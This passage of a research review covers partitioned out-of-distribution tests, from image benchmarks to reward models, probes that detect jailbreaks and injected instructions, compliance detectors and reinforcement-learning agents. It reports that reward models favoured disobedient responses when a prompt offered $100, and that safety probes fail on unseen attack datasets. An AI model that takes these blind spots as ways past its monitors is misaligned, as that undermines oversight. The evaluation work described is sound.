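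Treating the test subset as the unit of analysis is safer. To compare two training methods, researchers can average the difference between them within each test subset and run the statistical test on those seven averages instead of on all 42 differences. Because both methods are evaluated on the same test examples, much of the difficulty of each subset cancels, as it does when Dimitriadis and colleagues compare two models' drops. The seven averages are still not fully independent, since the training sets overlap.

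With so few subsets, even a method that wins on all of them may not have a statistically significant lead. If two methods were equally good, there would be a 12.5% chance (2 × (1/2)⁴) that one of them would win on all four subsets of PACS. A test that counts only wins therefore needs at least six subsets to reach the 5% level, because the chance of one method winning on all six is 3.1%. A test that also uses the size of each win can reach significance with fewer subsets, but only by assuming something about how the differences are distributed.

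Hocking and colleagues' tests avoid some of these problems by comparing models fold by fold within one subset. These tests can show that two models differ on that subset, but not that the difference would appear on other subsets.

### Claims about new subsets

Repeating a study with new random seeds measures how much the results depend on chance in training, but not how much they would change with different subsets. In the 2021 results, ERM's average on PACS was 85.5%, with a standard error of 0.2 points over three repeats. The four scores averaged were 97.2% on photos, 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches.

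Suppose these four styles were a random sample from a large population of styles. The 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy over that population would be:

Mean ± t × standard deviation / √(number of subsets) = 85.5 ± 3.18 × 8.1 / √4 = 85.5 ± 12.9

The interval runs from about 73% to 98%, and more pictures of the same four styles would hardly narrow it. Even this interval is optimistic, because PACS uses deliberately chosen styles, and no formula can correct for the ones it leaves out.

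Li and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. They prove an upper limit on a model's error on new subsets, assuming that the training subsets and the new ones are random draws from the same population. The limit is the training error plus several terms, one of which depends only on the number of training subsets, n:

3 × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

δ sets the level of confidence, and δ = 0.025 corresponds to 95%. With four subsets, the term is 2.2, so the limit provides no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 0.1 only with about 2,000 subsets, however many examples each one contains. Some datasets have this many subsets, such as those divided by reviewer or code repository, but those divided by hospital or drawing style do not. The formula has to cover the worst case, so real models often do much better than it guarantees.

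Measured robustness can depend heavily on which subset is used for testing, as it does in Camelyon17. In 2021, models trained on images from three hospitals had an average accuracy of 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. Koh and colleagues had chosen the fifth for testing because its images looked the most unusual, and they had used the fourth to decide when to stop training, which slightly favours it. The models would probably have looked considerably more robust if the two hospitals had swapped roles.

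## Whether out-of-distribution scores add to in-distribution scores

A partitioned benchmark takes more work than a random split. If models that score higher on in-distribution tests also score higher on out-of-distribution tests, a random split is enough to choose between them.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that ID and OOD scores often rise together. For each of several datasets, they trained many models on the same kind of data, tested each one on ID and OOD data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They trained over 3,000 models in all, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to vision transformers.

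They scaled both axes of the plot with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a gain from 97% to 98% covers more distance on the axis than a gain from 57% to 58%. On these axes, the models often lay close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for.

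| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photos collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite pictures | Later years, scored by the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
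| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, changing its hyperparameters or giving it less data moved it along the line but not off it.

There were exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was only 0.44. On the hospital dataset Camelyon17, there was no clear line. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

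Even if R² is high, a developer can't necessarily use ID scores to choose between two good models. Much of the variation in these plots is between weak and strong models, while developers usually choose among candidates with similar ID scores.

### A high correlation with a large drop

The line can lie far below the diagonal on which ID and OOD accuracy are equal. Miller and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified setting, where each of two classes is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier:

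Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The random movement hardly matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

Suppose the shift halves the distance between the centres and leaves the spread unchanged, so α/γ is 0.5. Models with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% then have OOD accuracies of about 66%, 74% and 88%. The ranking is the same on both tests, but every model loses 11 to 16 points. So even if a random split is enough to pick the best model, an OOD test is still needed to measure how accurate a model will be on the new data.

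The example also shows that a smaller generalisation gap does not necessarily mean a more robust model. The gap is 16 points at an ID accuracy of 90% and 11 points at 99%, although all three models lie on the same line. A better measure is effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD score lies above the score the line predicts from its ID score. Pretraining sometimes changes a model's position relative to the line. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, fine-tuned models stayed on the usual line.

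The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. This is another reason to be cautious about splits found by searching for a model's failures.

### Higher ID scores with lower OOD scores

If models differ mainly in how much they rely on the colour of the nets to recognise fruit, the one that scores highest on the ID test would score lowest in a shop that swaps the colours. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such inverse correlations in real data.

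They started with ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, changing the number of epochs moved ID and OOD accuracy in opposite directions.

The ID accuracies were so close together that this pattern was hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for being sensitive to the same features. These models covered a wider range of accuracies, which made it much clearer that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

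The choice of models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot, the falling trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had almost equal ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical line in a larger 2022 study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

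Model selection can also hide a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. A benchmark that selects models using validation data from the training subsets never tests those with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy, so its results can't show that such models exist.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five further datasets, this time using ordinary training methods and testing after every epoch. One was Wild-Time's task of predicting a paper's field from its title, where the best epoch for ID score was clearly different from the best epoch for OOD score. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off is not a fixed limit, since the best published methods for Camelyon17 exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

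Errors in the labels can contribute to the same pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data can make the correlation negative if the inputs also contain nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task.

### The misspecification argument

Features such as the nets are called spurious because they predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Many OOD benchmarks are meant to show whether models rely on such features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy cannot show this. If its OOD data penalised reliance on spurious features, models that used them would score higher on the ID test but lower on the OOD test, and the correlation would not hold. They call a benchmark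 misspecified if its shift does not have this effect.

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes the shift that a benchmark needs. The link between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A simple case shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Suppose one classifier looks only at the fruit and is right 85% of the time in every shop. Another looks only at the net and is right 90% of the time in the old shops. If nets indicate the right fruit 88% of the time in the new shop, the net classifier wins both tests, and nothing in the scores reveals that it ignores the fruit. If they do so 70% of the time, it wins the ID test and loses the OOD test. In general, let p be the accuracy of the net classifier in the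 old shops, q its accuracy in the new one, and s the accuracy of the fruit classifier. The ranking changes if:

p > s > q

This can happen without the link reversing, but a small change in the link is not enough. That may be why ImageNet-V2 still shows an almost perfect line despite an estimated correlation shift of 0.49, although the estimate may be unreliable.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined leading OOD datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Most showed accuracy on the line, and only a few met the conditions for testing reliance on spurious features. For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change the link between a feature and a label.

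A shift that penalises spurious features breaks the linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD scores, but the relationship can also break for other reasons. Gaussian noise broke it in the CIFAR-10 experiment, which Miller and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the noise and the natural variation of the pictures. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. They also found that OOD scores varied more when the test set contained many versions of a few pictures. This may partly explain the Camelyon17 results, since many patches there come from the same slide.

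Whether the scores fall on a line depends on the models as well as the data. If all the models compared rely on the nets to the same degree, their scores can fall on a line even when the new shop reverses the colours. The comparison therefore needs models that differ in which features they use.

### Reversals that pooling hides

A benchmark can show the line overall and still contain many examples on which better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for them with a method called OODSelect:

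1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data, and record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
2. Decide how many OOD examples to select.
3. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible.
4. Use 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose its settings, then measure the correlation on the remaining 20%.

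The table shows the largest selection for which the correlation was still −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest reversed selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
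| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections of images and tested on a fifth, where they classified each image as normal or abnormal. Over the whole fifth collection, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.85, but on a selection of 50,000 of its images, it was −0.83. Models with higher ID accuracy therefore tended to do worse on these images, which made up 70% of the collection, and had higher OOD accuracy overall only because they did much better on the other 30%.

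Images with no finding made up 39% of a selection of 55,000 and 38% of the whole collection, so the selection does not simply consist of one of the two classes. But patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the selection. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats photographed in infrared, while those left out were more like the training data, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

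Random selections kept the positive correlation. Selecting the examples that most models got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Selecting the OOD examples whose embeddings were farthest from the ID data often gave a positive correlation, so distance from the training data alone does not explain it either. A split that maximises distance can therefore miss these failures.

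Caution is still warranted because OODSelect chooses examples using the models' results. The reversal also appeared in models held out from the search, even when the two groups contained different network designs. But almost any test set will contain some examples that favour weaker models, and a search can collect them. Running the same search on ID test examples would show how much of the effect comes from the shift. For PACS, the selection is so small that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suggest it may not be informative.

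They also discuss the view that a correlation which helps on the OOD data as a whole is not spurious. The pooled score is the right one for a hospital that wants the fewest errors overall and whose patients resemble the full OOD set. But a model with a lower pooled score would serve the patients in the reversed selection better.

Pooling can hide other failures too, such as those that Teterwak and colleagues found on poorly aligned pictures.

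### Tests of unfamiliar inputs

One reply to the misspecification argument is that OOD tests are useful for more than detecting reliance on spurious features. Ye and colleagues note that much research has used datasets dominated by diversity shift, such as PACS. A model that fails on the sketches in PACS has a real weakness, even if its ID score predicted the failure.

Some benchmark designers even prefer this kind of shift. *NICO++* (2023) presents as an advantage that its dataset has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift (change in which label goes with a given input) of the image benchmarks it compares. If the misspecification argument is right, a benchmark without concept shift is a poor test of reliance on shortcuts.

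The two positions are compatible if each benchmark comes with a statement of what it tests. But where in-distribution and OOD accuracy have a tight linear relationship, this reply justifies the OOD test only as a measure of how accurate a model will be. It does not show that the test ranks models differently from a random split.

Diversity shift can also change the ranking if the models handle unfamiliar inputs differently. For example, the language model in the materials study and the neural network for protein chains both fell in the ranking on the OOD tests.

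### What a partition needs to change the ranking

The ranking can change only if the left-out subset differs from the training data in a way that affects the candidate models unequally. A shortcut that some models use more than others might work less well on the subset, or only some models might generalize to its inputs. If the subset is harder for every model, all the scores fall and the order can stay the same.

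The training subsets must also leave the shortcut intact. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label is +90% in one subset, +80% in another and −90% in the third, on which standard methods do badly. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a subset with a link of −80%, accuracy on the worst subset comes much closer to the median, because models tested on the −90% subset can now learn from another subset with a reversed link. To test reliance on colour, a researcher therefore has to hold out both reversed subsets together.

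Developers can check whether a partition changes the ranking by plotting the ID and OOD scores of a varied group of models, including some checkpoints from earlier epochs. Each left-out subset needs its own plot, since pooling can hide a reversal. If the order is nearly the same in every plot, developers can choose between similar models by their scores on a random split and keep the OOD test for estimating accuracy under shift. The check requires labelled OOD examples. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict OOD performance without such labels, and finds that most do well on artificially corrupted images but generally fail on natural shifts.

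A shortcut can work in every subset, even when the subsets differ greatly in other ways. Stanford HAI describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, but a model can learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. If every hospital takes its images after treatment, leaving out one hospital at a time will not expose this shortcut, however much the scanners differ. The test set would need images of collapsed lungs without a tube.

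## Partitioned tests of language-model classifiers, reward models and agents

Language-model developers often have labelled data for only some of the situations their systems will encounter. People can check an answer about a grocery list, but perhaps not one about an unsolved research problem. A detector of malicious prompts trains on attacks that have already been collected, and an agent trains in the few simulated environments that have been built. Developers can hold out some of their data or environments to estimate how well training carries over to situations they have no data for.

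### Reward models and GENIES

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train or monitor that model. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether reward models trained on responses that people can judge would also work on responses that people can't. Nobody can test this directly, so they tested similar shifts for which the right answers are known, such as training on easy problems and testing on hard ones.

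Each test pairs a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing. A full transfer matrix of their 68 datasets would contain 4,556 such pairs. They picked 69 by hand, in eight categories:

| Category | Example of a source | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Response quality | Poor responses and worse ones | Good responses and better ones |
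| Difficulty | Easy visual puzzles | Hard visual puzzles |
| Similarity to pretraining data | General instructions | Invented logic puzzles |
| Encoding | General instructions | Instructions to answer in Spanish |
| Context | Maths questions | Fiction about someone who is good at maths |
| Unwanted personas | General instructions | Instructions combined with an offer of $100 for disobeying |
| Spurious cues | The better response is always shorter | The better response is always longer |

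The first six categories contain large shifts of a general kind. The last two probe for specific failures.

In 2023, Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to choose the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. After training on Python problems, it chose correctly for 84% of US history questions. This result doesn't show that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows its instruction, because a model trained on Python problems chose correctly only 42% of the time when the instructions asked for a wrong answer. Training on such instructions brought the score to 95%. Models also preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying.

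Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models favoured responses typical of text on the internet. They compared each model with a rule that picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable to the language model. The fine-tuned model's choices matched this rule on 70% of target examples and matched the correct answers on only 66%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning picks up whatever features were common in pretraining, but they describe their evidence for this as weak. Alternatively, the model may have learned low perplexity as a shortcut because it went with good responses in the source data. However, how well the rule worked on a source dataset only weakly predicted whether the model and the rule would make the same mistakes on the target (a correlation of 0.2).

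Larger models did better on the six general categories but not on the two that test for specific failures. A developer who tested only the general categories would have concluded that increasing model size was solving the problem.

### How the fifteen benchmark shifts were chosen

Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 of the 69 shifts for the GENIES benchmark, aiming for a diverse set on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly. As with WILDS, the scores are therefore not evidence of how often reward models fail.

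Their main measure uses three accuracies on the target: S, after training on the source; Z, from the perplexity rule without fine-tuning; and T, after training on target data (a test-to-test baseline).

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

For example, if S is 75%, Z is 55% and T is 95%, differential elicitation is (75 − 55) / 95, or 21%. Subtracting Z prevents a training method from getting credit for what the model could already do. If a method did as well as training on the target itself, average differential elicitation would be 48%.

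| Method | ID accuracy | Differential elicitation on the 15 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift (MMS) | 86% | 12% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), better of two prompts | 84% | 9% |
| Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) | 53% | 4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt-tuning | 84% | −1% |

LoRA, the ordinary fine-tuning method here, trains a small set of added weights. MMS, LAT and CCS are probing methods. They leave the model's weights unchanged and look for a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) that separates good responses from bad ones. MMS, for example, computes this direction by subtracting the average activations for bad responses from the average for good ones.

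LoRA had the highest ID accuracy but only a third of MMS's differential elicitation, so choosing a method by ID accuracy would have meant choosing the wrong one for these shifts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because Clymer and colleagues chose the shifts partly because LoRA failed on them. The two methods tied on the general shifts. Nearly two thirds of MMS's lead comes from the shift from short to long responses, where LoRA nearly always chose the wrong response and MMS did somewhat better than guessing. MMS was still close to guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

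A few target examples in the training data can completely change the result of such a test. Replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples did so on most of the shifts examined. The preference for short responses was an exception and persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it.

These figures describe models from 2023. Evidence from 2026 on whether directions like these transfer comes from a related use, in detectors.

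### Malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, February 2026) applied leave-one-subset-out testing to detectors of malicious prompts. Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or other documents that an agent reads, and ordinary harmless text. Two of the datasets used identical system prompts, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 subsets in turn.

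The detectors are linear probes that read a language model's activations as it processes a prompt. Fomin tested them on four models:

| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

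Cross-validation makes the four look almost equally good, while the held-out datasets separate them clearly.

Six datasets have official test sets, and accuracy on each fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points when its whole dataset was left out of training. Harder prompts are unlikely to explain these drops, because both scores for a dataset come from prompts from the same source. A smaller training set is also an unlikely cause, since even the largest dataset supplies only 14% of the prompts.

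Results on a dataset with one model also do little to predict results with another. The probe detected 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents, when applied to Llama's activations, but none when applied to those of the smaller Qwen model.

Eleven of the 17 subsets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so AUC cannot be computed for each of them separately. The pooled AUC compares prompts scored by 17 different probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. Part of the gap may therefore come from shifts in scores between probes rather than from poorer ranking within each dataset. Both problems would affect a developer who needs one fixed threshold.

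### Evidence of dataset-specific shortcuts

When a dataset contains only one class, such as a company archive of harmless emails, a probe can easily learn to recognise the dataset instead of learning what an attack is. Fomin found that a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time using the activations, and 96.6% of the time using features computed by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. But single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points across five datasets that mixed harmless and malicious prompts.

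To find shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight w that the probe gives a feature when it trains on all datasets with the weight it gives the same feature when one dataset is left out:

Retention = lowest value of (w without one dataset) / (w with all datasets)

A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.25. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% counted as shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The share for Llama ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the threshold.

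A feature's weight can also fall because a similar feature replaces it, so low retention does not prove that the feature caused errors. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts found for Llama, the pooled AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and training the probe to ignore which dataset they came from, changed results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the directions that best identify a dataset made detection worse on average. According to Fomin, this is because some of these directions also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious.

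### Compliance detectors and held-out families

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) audits detectors that check whether a text complies with a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. It tests several existing detectors and its own probe. Like MMS, the probe uses the difference between two averages, here the average activations for compliant texts and for violating texts.

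The study used 11 datasets from two families. The compliance family consists of OmniCompliance, which covers 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and three TRIDENT datasets on finance, law and medicine. The safety family consists of seven datasets of harmful or harmless prompts and responses.

| What the probe trained on | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.849 (0.777 to 0.976) |
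| The ten other datasets | 0.728 |
| Only the other family | 0.55 and 0.48 |

The probe's accuracy was close to chance when a whole family of datasets was held out. A developer who held out only single datasets would have missed this. The same choice between holding out single datasets and whole families arises with jailbreak datasets.

A classifier based only on word frequencies averaged 0.728 on single held-out datasets, the same as the probe, but the two did well on different datasets. On OmniCompliance, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-frequency classifier 0.523. On TRIDENT's legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the word-frequency classifier 0.865.

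The transfer matrix suggests that the family names are partly misleading. Probes trained on single safety datasets averaged 0.74 on OmniCompliance but 0.43 on the TRIDENT datasets. Probes trained on single TRIDENT datasets averaged 0.59 on OmniCompliance. So for this probe, OmniCompliance is closer to the safety datasets than to the rest of the compliance family. The average for a held-out compliance family therefore combines one dataset to which safety data transfer well with three to which they do not.

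Some of the datasets are also nearly interchangeable. A probe trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 0.848 on BeaverTails, higher than the 0.810 scored by a probe trained on BeaverTails. Training on one and holding out the other is therefore an easy test. Fomin also warns that datasets built by similar methods make the gap look smaller than it would be in use.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that a decision threshold did not transfer between datasets even where the ranking did, and they recommend choosing a new threshold for each domain.

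### Crossing rules with scenarios

Holding out datasets cannot expose a shortcut that works in all of them, like the chest tubes in the lung images. Sadhu and colleagues found such a shortcut in OmniCompliance, where each example contains a rule and a scenario. When they deleted the rules and refitted the probe, its average AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.952 before. The wording of the scenario usually suggests whether there is a violation, so the probe didn't need the rule.

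They therefore built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer. Each of its 200 templates has two rules and two scenarios, which combine into four cases. In one template, the first rule lets a bank use simplified checks for dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. One scenario describes a retail account with $2,500, and the other describes an institutional account with the same balance.

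| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so a detector has to combine the rule and the scenario. The probe and the existing detectors that Sadhu and colleagues tried had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe trained on the crossed cases reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates, so the task is solvable. The same model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately.

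Like the compositional splits, this design divides the data by combinations rather than by source. It needs new examples because existing collections seldom contain all four cases.

### Agents trained in one environment at a time

An agent is a model that acts in several steps, such as searching a shop and then choosing a product. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which has the model try a task many times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (January 2026) applied train-on-one to four text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks).

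Llama-3.1-8B was trained in one environment for 150 steps and tested in all four. The table shows success rates averaged over the last four checkpoints and three repeats, with in-distribution scores in bold.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
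| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Training raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 points and lowered it in every other environment, by 4.4 points on average. The agents therefore became worse at tasks they could already do. Without the first row for comparison, their low OOD scores would look like a lack of transfer.

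How similar two environments looked was a poor predictor of transfer between them. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than it resembles Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, yet training in ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld by 8 points, while training in Sokoban lowered it by 5.

Liu and colleagues suggest that environments do less damage to other skills when their descriptions contain more information and their tasks need longer plans. They call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Four environments are a weak test of this idea, because many other properties would put them in roughly the same order.

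They then tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions during training. The combined success rate in the other environments rose by a relative 7% when the model was trained in ALFWorld, 33% for WebShop and 6% for Sokoban. For ALFWorld, they propose details such as a monitor that shows a page from WebShop. Researchers would have to avoid that detail for a clean test on WebShop, since it puts text from the held-out environment into training.

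Some of the held-out environments were not new to the model. Liu and colleagues had trained it on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld before reinforcement learning, because it otherwise almost never succeeded in SciWorld. This initial training helped the model keep the skills it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with the initial training and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. But skill in Sokoban, which the initial training left out, was more easily lost. Reinforcement learning in WebShop lowered success in Sokoban from 14.1% to 9.0% with the initial training and left it almost unchanged without it.

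### Leaving out one environment in LatentGym

Agents trained in several environments can do better in a new one. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) study whether agents learn from one task to the next. Each agent plays ten rounds of a game with a hidden regularity. In number guessing, for example, the target may always be 137 or 793, and an agent that notices this can soon stop searching the whole range.

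They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on four games, three of the four, or one. The table shows the total reward over ten rounds.

| Test game | Untrained | Trained on the three other games | Trained on this game | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 |
| Word Ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 |
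| Secretary (when to accept a candidate) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 |

The last three columns correspond to Other, Same and All in SOAK. Leave-one-subset-out training beat the untrained model on every game, by an average of 14%, which Mittal and colleagues present as evidence of generalisation. But this was only about an eighth of the gain from training on all four games. Pooling helped on every game, so the games do not seem to conflict.

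The OOD gain also may not come entirely from a better ability to learn between rounds. In Hangman, the leave-one-out model scored higher than the untrained model throughout but improved less. Its score rose from about 0.55 in the first round, when there was nothing to learn from, to 0.58 in the last, while the untrained model's rose from about 0.36 to 0.48.

Mittal and colleagues got a better result with a finer partition. When they held out a hidden regularity but kept the game in training, the trained model earned a reward of 6.11 on number guessing, compared with 2.82 for the untrained model.

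### The same questions in two formats

The subsets in these studies differ in many ways at once. But in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (July 2026) used the same multiple-choice science questions in both subsets and changed only the label at the start, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

They deliberately prepared a model to fail:

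1. Write answers for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly in format A and refuses in format B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name.
2. Fine-tune Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on equal numbers of answers from both. It then answers as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.
3. Train it by reinforcement learning on format A only, with a reward for each correct answer.
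4. Test it on new questions in both formats.

Accuracy in format A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy in format B fell from 40% to zero. Training on format B had the opposite effect. An ID test would have made the training look successful in both cases.

The model still knew the answers, since the questions were the same. What changed was how often it answered as each character. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a mixture in which character i has the share w_i and earns an average reward r_i in training:

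Average reward = Σ w_i r_i

If training can change only each character's share, it increases the shares of the characters with the highest reward until the others disappear. The reward depends only on behaviour in the training format, format A. Bob earns nothing in that format, so he disappears, and the ability to answer in format B disappears with him.

The pattern also held for three other language models, and when the two subsets were different collections of questions instead of labelled copies. A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each of whom answered under three of the labels. After training on three labels, accuracy was about 60% on those three and zero on the rest.

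Barzdukas and colleagues also used years as labels. They trained a model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. Each round fixed the model's errors on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. This imitates a developer who keeps updating a model with recent data and finds that it still fails on the next batch.

The design makes these failures almost inevitable, because no character answers under every label. If the mixture had also included a character who answers correctly in both formats, training on format A would have rewarded that character as much as Alice. According to Barzdukas and colleagues' mathematical analysis, whichever of the two started with the larger share would then have grown relative to the other. The experiment shows that a model can get good ID results and still fail completely elsewhere, but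 not that ordinary training leads to this outcome.

### Comparing the designs

In all of these studies, models scored much better when trained on the held-out subset itself, so the difficulty of the tasks does not explain the failures. People's ideas of which data belong together were unreliable, as the compliance datasets and the laboratory tasks show.

The sizes of the failures are harder to compare, because an AUC, a success rate and a total reward have different scales. Three of the studies report scores before training, which makes it possible to compute how much of the available gain carried over to a held-out subset:

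| Study | Gain with the test subset in training | Gain without it | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, MMS | 48% | 12% | 25% |
| Clymer and colleagues, LoRA | 48% | 4% | 8% |
| Mittal and colleagues | 4.48 | 0.56 | 12% |
| Liu and colleagues | 36.3 points | −4.4 points | −12% |

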